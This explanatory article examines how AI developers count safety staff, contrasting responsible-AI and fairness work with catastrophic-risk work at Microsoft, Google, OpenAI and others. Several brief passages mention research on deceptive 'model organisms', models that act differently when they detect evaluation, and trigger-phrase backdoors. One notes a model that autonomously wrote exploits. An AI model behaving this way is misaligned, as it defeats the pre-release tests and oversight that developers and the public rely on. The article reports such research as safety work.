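# Responsible-AI and fairness staff in AI developers' safety totals

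## Which teams are in question, and how a safety total is built

AI developers employ several kinds of staff to keep their systems from doing harm. Some check whether a lending model turns down women more often than equally creditworthy men. Others try to keep much more capable future systems under human control. Outsiders often ask how many people a company has working on "safety", or how much it spends on them, and the answer depends on which of these staff are counted.

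A hypothetical company has 60 people on catastrophic-risk safety, meaning work to prevent mass-casualty or irreversible harm from AI, including loss of human control over it. Another 240 work on bias, ethics review and the internal rules for releasing AI products. The company could accurately report a safety total of either 300 or 60, depending on whether it counts the second group. In some years Microsoft has published a headcount of the broader kind, under the heading "responsible AI". Google's regular responsible-AI reports give no headcount.

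The safety total is the resulting figure for people, money or computing power. Pooling means adding the 240 to the 60 in one published figure.

### What the staff do all week

Most of the 240 come under responsible AI (RAI), the corporate umbrella term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, reliability, safety and accountability in AI products. Many also belong to AI ethics, the research community and company teams that work on harms AI already does to people, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation.

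A fairness researcher measures and tries to reduce unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, gives the example of a bank auditing its credit-scoring model. The researcher runs the model on past applicants and compares approval and error rates across groups, including the fraction of applicants who repaid their loans that the model would have refused. If one group fares worse for no good reason, the researcher writes up the gap and adjusts the model before the bank starts using it.

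An ethics reviewer works more from documents than from data. If a product team wants to launch a well-being chatbot, for example, the reviewer reads the plan, asks who could be harmed, and requires the bot to tell users that it is neither a human nor a substitute for professional care and to direct people in danger to expert help. A responsible-AI governance officer, who may never open the chatbot, makes sure someone is accountable for it by naming an owner, writing down who may approve a release, and setting the level of harm that triggers an investigation. AI governance roles grew 17% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

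The 60 spend their time differently. An alignment researcher tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, even when nobody is checking. For example, the researcher might build a "model organism" by training a model to deceive, then test whether a proposed detection method catches it. A dangerous-capability evaluator tests what harm a model could do, either through misuse or on its own. Before a release, the evaluator might put the model in a sealed-off network full of vulnerable software and count how often it breaks in. Managers then use the result to help decide whether to release the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, records that Anthropic's Mythos system has already found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and written working exploits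 without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run.

These jobs don't cover everyone. Product-safety engineers, who build the filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous or abusive answers, could go in either group. A responsible AI champion is an employee with another main job who also promotes responsible-AI rules within a product group. The word "safety" is little help in sorting people. Stanford HAI lists safety as one of fourteen dimensions of responsible AI, alongside fairness, privacy and environmental sustainability, and illustrates it with an industrial control system that falls back to manual operation when its readings go out of bounds. Work on such a system is safety work, but few alignment researchers would consider it part of their field.

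### Two communities

AI ethics and catastrophic-risk safety developed separately and still publish in different places. AI ethics has two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), both dating from 2018. Both are peer-reviewed and feature work by computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists. Catastrophic-risk safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its newest work appears as preprints, on the labs' websites, or on forums such as LessWrong. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the two fields in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they could take 1,770 ethics papers directly from the two conferences' proceedings, but had to assemble 1,780 safety papers from an earlier dataset and the output of 35 labs and various individual researchers. They also found that ethics researchers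 have long worked on injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do.

The catastrophic-risk side took shape among the "rationalists" of the San Francisco Bay Area, a loose intellectual community worried about existential risk. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes that worry as a fringe obsession until recently. The community overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) recounts Anthropic's roots in both effective altruism and the worry about existential risk. Sympathetic grant-makers, above all Open Philanthropy, provided money. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes joining Open Philanthropy in 2019, as it set up a team to examine how much was at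 stake in transformative AI. One summary of the team's hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Six years later he left to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models, which suggests how close this community's funders and its favoured lab can be. AI ethics researchers have relied more on university posts and ordinary research grants, and their relations with the companies soured after some well-publicised dismissals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the two communities as struggling over scarce resources, including public attention and funding.

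### Headcount, full-time equivalents, money and computing power

Headcount is the number of people. A full-time equivalent (FTE) count weights each person by the fraction of working time spent on the task, so two people who each spend half their time on it count as one. The two counts are nearly the same for a specialist team but very different for champions. If the imaginary company also has 600 champions who each give a tenth of their time, they add 600 to the headcount and 60 to the FTE count.

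A safety total can be a budget, which covers pay, contractors, outside auditors and computing bills. It can also be measured in computing power, or compute, usually as the processor time a team gets for its experiments. Pooling changes compute much less than headcount, because alignment researchers train and test models all week and ethics reviewers do not. If the company's 60 catastrophic-risk staff use 4% of its research compute and the other 240 use 0.2%, pooling multiplies the headcount by five but raises the compute figure only from 4% to 4.2%. A company that wants to look generous therefore has a reason to publish headcount, and a critic who wants to know about alignment experiments has a reason to ask for compute.

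Outsiders have trouble getting even the headcount. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical FTEs they had on safety research teams. Its example topics included dangerous-capability evaluations, alignment evaluations and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). Neither fairness nor ethics review was among them, though the list ended in "etc." To prevent double counting, the institute told companies to count each person once, by primary team. The answer is therefore effectively a headcount, in which a champion counts as zero, as does a product engineer who spends two days a week on alignment. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of the three gave numbers. The Chinese developer Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", but for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as filters and jailbreak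 prevention (stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules). The institute had asked companies to distinguish that kind of work from forward-looking research.

### From a total to a share

A bare total means little without the size of the company, so people usually convert it into a safety share:

safety share = safety total ÷ base

The base might be all employees, all AI staff, or the whole research budget. The imaginary company might have 6,000 employees, including 1,500 AI researchers and engineers.

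| Who counts | Safety total | Share of 6,000 employees | Share of 1,500 AI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk staff only | 60 | 1% | 4% |
| Plus responsible-AI and ethics staff | 300 | 5% | 20% |
| Plus champions, in FTEs | 360 | 6% | 24% |
| Plus champions, by headcount | 900 | 15% | 60% |

For each share in the right-hand column, the numerator and denominator should cover the same people. Suppose 90 of the governance officers and ethics reviewers work in the legal department, which the 1,500 excludes. The share in the second row is then 210 ÷ 1,500, or 14%, rather than 20%. The 60% is even less reliable, because most champions could be product managers, whom the 1,500 also excludes. Even without the 20% and 60% figures, the company can choose between reporting 1% and 14% without changing anyone's work.

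The base can also change while the safety teams stay the same size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job postings in about a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI cautions that postings show which roles a company wants to fill and reveal little about its current staff. But growth in sales staff would lower any safety share calculated from total employees. If the imaginary company hires 2,000 salespeople, its catastrophic-risk share falls from 1% to 0.75% even if nobody leaves the safety team. AI staff or research spending looks like a better base for judging whether safety work keeps pace with work on making models more capable. A spending target is ambiguous unless it specifies its base.

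### Who uses the figures

Staff use safety totals as evidence about their own employers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), and that only about 16 were left. Because he counted only this group, the 14 departures amounted to nearly half the total, whereas they would be 9% of a pooled team of 150. Prospective staff take notice too. Lazzaro (2024) reported that growing distrust of OpenAI, after a former board member said the company had misled the board about its safety standards, might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers.

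Investors want to know whether safety work adds to a company's value or reduces it. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* treated Anthropic's share offering as a test of this, arguing that a premium valuation would show that the market does not see safety as a hindrance. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for that offering, says on its opening page that the company's legal structure fits its commitment to AI "safety and responsibility", a phrase that could describe a safety total with or without responsible-AI and fairness staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the same document for signs that the company would make real sacrifices for safety, and concluded that it was playing down its willingness to do so. A staffing figure would help answer his question only if it separated staff whose work might delay a release from staff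 whom any large consumer business would employ.

Legislators and regulators use resource figures to check whether a developer has the means to keep its promises. The European Union has a voluntary code for companies that want a clear route to complying with its AI Act. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the boards of companies that sign must make sure that the people managing "systemic" risks have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The companies must also describe to the EU's AI Office the resources they give to their internal evaluation teams. How much is enough depends on the level of risk, and the measure sets no percentage. The code also doesn't settle which staff count. The four risks it singles out are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, which suggests counting only the 60. But it also lists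 discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that can cause systemic risk, so a company's lawyers could argue for including the fairness researchers.

Campaigners and journalists use the figures to press companies in public. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. Her reasons for alarm included the technology's errors and its effects on mental health. Responsible-AI staff work on these harms too, so it matters a good deal whether her estimate includes them.

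### Four views on counting

Many people concerned with catastrophic risk want the safety total to include only catastrophic-risk work. Many AI ethics researchers also want their own work left out, because they do not accept "AI safety" as a name for it. Supporters of pooling want one published total for everyone whose job is to keep AI from harming people. Supporters of separate reporting want companies to list the two kinds of work separately and state how they count staff who do both.

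## What Microsoft, Google and other large firms report

Microsoft's figures are the most useful for seeing how these four views would differ in practice, because the company published a responsible-AI headcount two years in a row and gave some detail about who was in it. Google has given less detail. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have named teams but not said how large they are.

### Microsoft's headcount in 2023 and 2024

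Microsoft reported in 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. Its first annual *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) gave a total of over 400, more than half of them full time. Microsoft said the number grew by 16.6% in the second half of 2023, which would bring a base of 350 to about 408.

Microsoft's "responsible AI community" includes people in research, policy, engineering, sales and other functions. Some are subject experts and others set up compliance procedures. The full-time members include the AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's systems to find weaknesses, and staff who check whether products are ready to launch. The Office of Responsible AI writes internal policies and runs reviews of riskier projects.

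Microsoft also had over 140 champions, more than 50 of them new in 2023. Senior leaders pick them from their own parts of the company. One champion worked with the team building Copilot for Security, a tool that helps security analysts investigate attacks, and helped the team realise that the project might need a Sensitive Uses review. This is Microsoft's extra scrutiny for AI that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights. The champion then helped the reviewers and the product team list the risks, such as analysts coming across offensive material at work. Microsoft doesn't say how many hours this took, or how many hours champions give in general. It describes them as training "other members of the responsible AI community", so they are evidently members themselves, and they make up about a third of the 400.

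Microsoft's figures for the two years are hard to reconcile. If the 2023 total was exactly 350, it included 221 part-timers. If more than half of the 408 people in the 2024 report were full-time, at most 203 were part-time. The number of part-timers therefore fell by at least 18, even though Microsoft was recruiting champions that year. The number of full-timers rose by at least 76, while the total rose by only 58. Some part-timers may have gone full-time or left, or Microsoft may have changed its definition of full-time. The 16.6% rise in the total does not by itself measure growth in effort, because the mix of full-time and part-time staff also changed.

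### From 400 people to full-time equivalents

Suppose, to keep the numbers round, that the 2024 total was 200 full-time and 200 part-time people, and that the part-timers gave an average fraction *f* of their working time to responsible AI. Then

FTE = 200 + 200*f*

For 2023 the same sum is 129 + 221*f*. Microsoft has not published a value for *f*, so outsiders can only try several.

| Part-timers' average share of time (*f*) | FTEs in 2023 | FTEs in the 2024 report |
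|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 151 | 220 |
| 0.25 | 184 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 240 | 300 |

If part-timers gave the same share of their time in both years, FTEs grew by between 25% and 46%, faster than the headcount. But that share may well have changed, since the part-time group did. If part-timers gave half their time in 2023 and a tenth a year later, the total fell from 240 to 220 FTEs while the headcount rose.

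Champions probably lower *f*. If 140 of the 200 part-timers were champions giving a tenth of their time, and the other 60 gave half, they would add 14 and 30 FTEs, bringing the total to 244. Those fractions are guesses, but a total of 300 would require the part-timers, champions included, to spend an average of half their working week on responsible AI.

### The Center for AI Policy's estimate

The figure of 300 is an assumption from *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), a critique that the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, published the same month as the 2024 report. The center wanted to know how many people at Microsoft were protecting the public from extreme risks. It divided 300 FTEs by 7,133, the number of AI employees that the data firm glass.ai had counted at Microsoft in March 2023. The result is 4.2%, which the center rounded to "at most" 4% because the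 AI workforce had presumably grown since.

"At most" is too strong, because it holds only if 300 is a ceiling, and 300 was an assumption. By headcount the share would be 5.6%, and with *f* at 0.1 it would be 3.1%. The dates also don't match, but using Microsoft's own 2023 figures with the 2023 workforce easily reduces the mismatch and gives a share between 2.1% and 3.4% for the values of *f* in the table. Microsoft's total also includes salespeople and policy staff, whom glass.ai may not have counted as AI employees, and that is harder to correct. Still, every version of the calculation gives a share in the low single digits, and the center was right that "400 people" sounds like more than it is.

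The center's larger complaint was about what these people do. It gave two examples of work that it thought had little to do with safety, but the first is a mistake. It wrote that the responsible-AI team had been "accelerating scientific discovery in natural sciences", and remarked that helping biologists and chemists is different from making Microsoft's AI safe. In the 2024 report, that phrase describes one goal of Accelerating Foundation Models Research, an academic grant programme through which Microsoft had given 212 lead researchers at 117 institutions access to AI models on its cloud service. The scientists were outsiders working on their own projects, so the example is no evidence of how Microsoft's 400 spent their time.

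The other example does concern Microsoft's own researchers, who had built a prototype Excel add-in that helps people check AI-generated code and had studied when code suggestions are most useful to programmers. The Center for AI Policy thought this work was closer to market research than safety research. Microsoft presents the add-in as a way to stop users from relying too heavily on AI output, which is a real product risk, though far from a catastrophic one. The study of code suggestions fits the center's description better.

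A stronger example in the same report is GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, whose team listed as a risk that the product might fail to make developers more productive. As part of measuring risk, Microsoft then reported that 90% of the developers in a study at the consultancy Accenture believed they wrote better code with it. A company has good reason to study this, but few people would consider the staff who do so safety staff.

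The Center for AI Policy searched the 2024 report for words associated with extreme risks, such as "catastrophe", "weapon", "virus" and "nuclear", and found none. The search missed a sentence in which Microsoft said it planned to have outside testers examine highly capable models for dangers "related to biosecurity and cybersecurity". Microsoft also named OpenAI's alignment research and its preparedness framework (OpenAI's procedure for tracking severe risks) among the foundations for deploying both companies' technology safely. Many Microsoft products ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI employees were doing some of the catastrophic-risk work behind those products. This is partly why a narrow count of safety staff at Microsoft would have come out low.

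### Reviews and red-team operations after 2024

Microsoft then stopped giving the number. The pages on staff and governance in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describe a hierarchy of roles but give no total for the people in them. A corporate vice president answers for each group's compliance, a division lead runs the process, and lead champions keep their teams informed. The main text of its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) doesn't give a responsible-AI headcount either.

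Both reports also give other numbers about people. Microsoft recorded 6,798 attendances at seven training sessions in 2024, and 99% of employees had completed an ethics course with a responsible-AI component. In the 2026 report, Microsoft says more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped redraft its Responsible AI Standard, the company's single rulebook for AI risks, and more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on threats to AI agents. These figures show how many people the training and consultation reached, but they can't be turned into a total for responsible-AI staff, because an engineer who attends one workshop still works full-time on something else.

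The figures that Microsoft does repeat from year to year are mostly counts of work done.

| Source | Responsible-AI staff | Sensitive Uses cases | Generative-AI reviews | AI Red Team operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2023 statement | Nearly 350, 129 full-time | – | – | – |
| 2024 report | Over 400, more than half full-time | 300 in 2023 | – | – |
| 2025 report | No total in its staffing pages | 77% involved generative AI; no total | Over 1,300 in 2024 | 67 in 2024 |
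| 2026 report | None | Over 450, July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500, July 2025 to June 2026 | Over 100 in 2025 |

Microsoft's generative-AI reviews nearly doubled between the last two reports, and its red-team operations rose by about half. The staff may have grown too, but these increases don't establish that, because Microsoft was also changing how it did the work. By 2026, employees launching a product answered a short set of factual questions, and software then directed them to the requirements that applied. Microsoft had also built tools that generate and score tests automatically. With enough automation, the same number of reviewers, or fewer, could handle more cases.

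The cases also vary in size, though each adds one to the total. Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report, went through a Sensitive Uses review in which Microsoft's specialists set requirements for testing and human approval. The product team tested it on 40,000 reports with more than 100 radiologists before wider release. Another case might need a few meetings.

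In the 2026 figures, Microsoft includes some employees who build custom AI systems for customers in its responsible-AI community, and says they submitted about 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases. If Microsoft published a headcount on this basis, it would include people who submit systems for review as well as people who review them. Readers would probably take "responsible-AI staff" to mean the reviewers.

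The total could also be too low, because product teams do a good deal of safety work. The developers of Phi, a family of small language models, repeatedly attacked each version and retrained it on what they learned. For Phi 3, Microsoft reports an average reduction of 75% in harmful output. For a later version that accepts speech, the same team did fairness work too, comparing transcription accuracy across age groups and genders and finding very small differences. Microsoft doesn't say whether it counts these developers as part of the responsible-AI community.

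### Extreme risks in Microsoft's later reports

The Center for AI Policy's word search would produce different results now. In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other organisations made voluntary commitments on the risks of the most advanced AI. These commitments led to Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, under which the company monitors models for capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. An update in early 2026 described how Microsoft tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company also worked with eight outside firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

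Some of Microsoft's research would count as catastrophic-risk work even under a strict definition. Its researchers found that reasoning models behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated, which matters to anyone who relies on pre-release tests. They also built a scanner for hidden behaviours planted in a model during training and set off by a trigger phrase. Microsoft had also started to build its own general-purpose models, such as MAI-Thinking-1, so it could no longer leave as much of this work to OpenAI.

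The center had asked Microsoft for more information about who was working on extreme risks and what they were doing. Two years later, there is a fair amount of information about the work, but none of it shows how many people are involved. Even a good staff count would leave out the eight outside organisations, though a budget would include any fees Microsoft pays them.

Readers also can't estimate the number from the space the subject gets. The same 2026 report covers a Minecraft game that teaches children how AI works, a guide to scams for older adults, and the cooling water at a data centre in Quincy, Washington. If Microsoft resumed publishing its headcount and included staff who work on such activities, the figure could grow by hundreds without adding anyone who works on loss of control.

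### Google

Google's best-known figure is a target of 200 people for its responsible-AI research group. Marian Croak, the vice president in charge of the group, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event in May 2021 that Google would double the group to that size. The announcement came a few months after the contested exits of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical-AI team. A follow-up in 2022 turned up few details about how the expansion was going.

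Google has separately claimed more than 200 full-time responsible-AI staff. That may not mean the plan was fulfilled, because Croak was talking about researchers in one group. A company-wide figure could also include policy staff, product reviewers and engineers. If it does, Google could reach 200 without hiring any researchers.

Comparing Google with Microsoft is even riskier, because Microsoft's 400 people may not represent twice the staff time of Google's 200. Suppose all of Google's 200 work full time on responsible AI, but half of Microsoft's 400 spend only a tenth of their time on it. Microsoft would then have 220 FTEs to Google's 200. The two figures may also describe different years.

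Like Microsoft, Google now mostly reports counts of activities. Its 2025 and 2026 responsible-AI reports give figures such as 350 red-team exercises, but not staff numbers. The 350 exercises can't be compared directly with Microsoft's 100 or so operations, because one company's "operation" may cover several of another's "exercises" and neither count shows how many hours or people were involved.

### Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic

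None of these four appears to have published a responsible-AI headcount to put beside Microsoft's 400.

The closest figure for OpenAI is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate of about 16 remaining safety researchers. It isn't comparable to Microsoft's 400, because Kokotajlo was counting one kind of specialist from memory, while Microsoft was counting everyone with a responsible-AI role, including salespeople. A comparison would require either Microsoft's number of catastrophic-risk specialists or OpenAI's number of everyone who works on bias, privacy, product safety and policy, and neither company has published that number.

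Meta broke up its central responsible-AI team in 2023 and moved most of its members to other AI work. After a move like that, a headcount can miss people who still test models for bias and include people who kept their old titles but now work on product features. Without job descriptions or time records, an outsider can't tell which has happened.

### What large companies expect to spend

In a survey included in Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, 41% of companies with annual revenue above $30 billion expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $25 million is less than 0.1% of revenue.

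The survey groups companies by revenue, which doesn't show whether they develop advanced models. A large bank could spend $25 million on checking its lending models for bias, protecting customer data and training staff to use chatbots. It could correctly report all of that as responsible-AI spending, even though none of it went toward keeping future AI systems under human control.

The 41% is also a share of companies, so it can't be added up into a spending total. "$25 million or more" could mean $25 million or $500 million, and the companies were reporting what they expected to spend. Calculating an AI developer's safety share would require that developer's actual spending, broken down by type of work, and its research budget for the same year.

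## The case for counting only catastrophic-risk work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than a decade, thinks that preventing human extinction and making banks' AI systems lend fairly are separate projects that need separate names. "Broadening definitions is usually foolish," he said in Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024), because it is wiser to think about different problems in different ways. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, made a milder version of the point in the same article, advising people to name their specific concern, such as deepfakes: "It's better to just be more precise about the concerns that you have."

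The two problems in Yudkowsky's example require different work. A bank can learn from past applicants, correct its model, and compensate people it wrongly refused, but researchers have no past extinctions to learn from, and nobody could correct a mistake that caused one.

Yudkowsky also suspects that people who work on AI bias are broadening the word "safety" to end efforts to prevent extinction. He offered this as a guess, and his argument about names doesn't depend on it. The guess fits poorly with the fact that many AI ethics researchers don't want their work called AI safety at all.

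### From separate names to a separate count

Neither Yudkowsky nor Aguirre was talking about headcounts. A company could use separate names for the two kinds of work and still count the staff in one total, so the case for a narrow safety total needs further claims.

One argument for counting only catastrophic-risk work is that the total should track work on the gravest risks. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could lead to human extinction. If a company says this about a technology it is trying to build, outsiders reasonably want to know how many of its staff are working to prevent it. They also have less reason to expect the company to do this work unprompted than to expect it to work on fairness. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined what companies gain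 from different kinds of safety research. Studying whether AI systems seek power, for example by gathering money or computing resources to pursue some other goal, may do little for a company's reputation today. Regulators can't easily require it, and some of the remedies could make products less capable. A lender with a biased model, by contrast, may already be breaking discrimination law. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still reject this argument.

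Supporters of a narrow total also say that little effort goes into catastrophic risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which argues for making AI developers insure against catastrophe, cites a survey that asked AI researchers how much priority safety research should get. One version of the question gave biased AI as an example of the problem and the other did not. The paper infers from the responses that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. But researchers' views on what should happen are weak evidence of what companies do, and counts of staff or papers are more direct evidence.

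A broad total can hide how small a company's catastrophic-risk effort is, and can also hide changes in it. Suppose the imaginary company loses half of its 60 catastrophic-risk staff and hires 30 more ethics reviewers. Its pooled total is still 300, so a reader who sees only that number will think nothing has changed. The Center for AI Policy made a similar complaint about Microsoft's figure of 400.

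The last claim is that a company will meet any target with the cheapest work that qualifies. Suppose a law required the imaginary company to have safety staff equal to 10% of its 1,500 AI researchers and engineers, or 150 people. Under a narrow definition, it would have to find 90 more specialists. Under a pooled definition, it would already comply and could let some of its 60 existing specialists go. Even without bad faith, the company would expand the teams that also help it sell products or satisfy regulators, and it would have no reason to expand the others.

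### Outside counts of papers and staff

Delaney, Guest and Williams, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included work on making AI systems unlikely to pose "large-scale misuse or accident risks". They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then read the titles and abstracts, and sometimes the full papers, to decide which were relevant.

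They had no explicit rule about fairness. Their scope excludes most fairness work, and a footnote separates tests for stereotypes, hate speech and privacy violations from the evaluations they counted. But to explain robustness, which means keeping a system reliable on unfamiliar inputs, they use the example of facial recognition that works less well on people of colour, which a fairness researcher would recognise as a fairness problem. Whether they counted a paper on that problem could have depended on whether its abstract described it in terms of unfamiliar inputs or discrimination.

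Improving human feedback was the largest category, with 31 of the 80 papers. In the best-known method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they would rate highly. This began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more useful and less likely to embarrass the company. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the parts of this research that benefit them soonest. They found only one paper on "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to misbehave) and none on how to use an AI system safely when its developer can't trust it.

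This pattern fits the claim that companies prefer safety work with other benefits, although human feedback may also have attracted researchers because it was producing results. The pattern is also a problem for the narrow view. All 80 papers passed a catastrophic-risk test, yet they were still heavily weighted towards commercially useful work, so a company could meet a narrow target by making its chatbot more polite.

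In *IAPS*, a post that shared the study on the forum LessWrong, Stein-Perlman (2024) called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, estimated in the comments that the dataset lacked about half of his company's interpretability papers from those years. Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had neither matched the title search nor appeared on the company's website. The dataset also included Anthropic's informal research updates, because Anthropic called them papers on its site, but left out DeepMind blog posts that Conmy thought were just as good. The 80 papers are therefore some evidence of which subjects companies favour, but much weaker evidence of which company does more research.

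Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worldwide were doing technical AI safety work and 500 were doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. His technical list has 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. His non-technical list has another 10 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and no entry for Anthropic. He used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate their staff numbers.

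He published no rule for fairness and ethics work. In his non-technical list, he counted 15 FTEs each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both work largely on AI's present effects on society. He counted 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a commenter who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them did anything specific to the risks of transformative AI. Another commenter noted that the list omitted university groups with "Responsible AI" in their names, which might belong on it depending on the definition. Whether an ethics group was counted seems to have depended partly on whether it turned up in a search for AI safety.

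The technical numbers are also rough. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which was listed as having 10 people, put the true figure at about 18. McAleese agreed that he had left out people who do some safety work alongside other research, a mix that is probably common at a large developer.

The most recent count is Olson's, from March 2026. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, she found that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (3.4%) worked full time on safety. It also says her column doesn't define "safety role", so there is no way to tell whether she counted fairness staff.

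| Count | What it covers | Rule for fairness and ethics work | Total at AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | None stated; scope excludes most of it | 80 at three companies |
| McAleese | Estimated FTEs, 2025 | None stated; some ethics institutes included | 90 technical and 20 non-technical at four companies |
| Olson, as summarised by Mentat | Full-time staff, 2026 | Undefined | About 373 at four companies |

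McAleese's lists include 25 people at OpenAI in total, while Mentat puts its safety staff at roughly 200. Hiring in the months between the two counts could explain some of the gap, but an eightfold difference more likely comes from differences in who was included. The larger number could include red-teamers, policy staff and people who handle abuse on the platform. It might also include fairness staff, but OpenAI would need a very large fairness team to account for most of the gap.

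Even so, both counts support the claim that the effort is small. McAleese's figures for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI add up to 105, or about 1% of the 11,000 employees in Olson's count. If McAleese missed two-thirds of the relevant staff, the share would still be about 3%.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI made the kind of promise that supporters of a narrow count would like to see. It pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years, to aligning superintelligence. A new team called Superalignment, under chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, would lead the work. OpenAI said this work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT and on other risks, including bias and discrimination, so the pledge did not cover fairness work.

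The amount was much less clear. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing a source, that OpenAI never explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and owed the team 20 of them, spread evenly at 5 units a year. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, the team's share would fall from 5% to about 0.6% by the fourth year, even though OpenAI would have kept its promise.

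According to Kahn's sources, the team didn't get even a modest version of this. Six people familiar with its work said it never came close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people. Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the trouble started, but Leike complained publicly under his own name.

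In summer 2024, a group of US senators wrote to ask OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). The original promise covered only compute secured by July 2023 and only work on superintelligence, but the senators' question left out both limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported. He presented this as what OpenAI had said a year earlier.

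OpenAI had some basis for saying that the compute was never meant for one team, because it wrote in its 2023 announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute". But those teams were supposed to contribute to aligning superintelligence, and "safety efforts" could also cover filters for ChatGPT or training it to refuse dangerous requests, which the company needed to do anyway. Kahn's reporting doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, because work by other teams might count and the four years run until July 2027. It does show that the team OpenAI had called its main bet on the problem didn't get enough compute.

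Supporters of a narrow count see this as a good example of why the purpose has to stay fixed, because once "superintelligence alignment" became "safety", OpenAI could count far more of its ordinary work. The narrow wording also let outsiders notice the change, but it did not get the team its processors. For that, the pledge would have needed a yearly amount and a published breakdown of compute use. Leaving out fairness work mattered little here, since ethics reviewers use hardly any compute. Product safety is the work most likely to fill a loosely defined 20%, and a narrow rule has to address that too.

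### Where catastrophe begins

Critics can object that "catastrophic" has no agreed definition. Even the people who count narrowly use different boundaries. OpenAI's pledge covered only superintelligence, so it excluded the risk of someone using an existing model to help make a biological weapon. Delaney and colleagues included that risk but didn't specify how many deaths or how much damage would make a harm "large-scale". McAleese told a commenter that his technical list covered misuse, misalignment and work on jailbreaks, much of which protects ordinary products. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, goes further and says the term "AI safety" was always broad.

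Some research is also hard to classify. Delaney and colleagues describe an Anthropic study that located concepts inside a language model, including "bias", "deception" and "power-seeking", and changed the model's behaviour by turning some of them up or down. The method could help both fairness and alignment researchers, so counting the study as catastrophic-risk work means judging why Anthropic did it.

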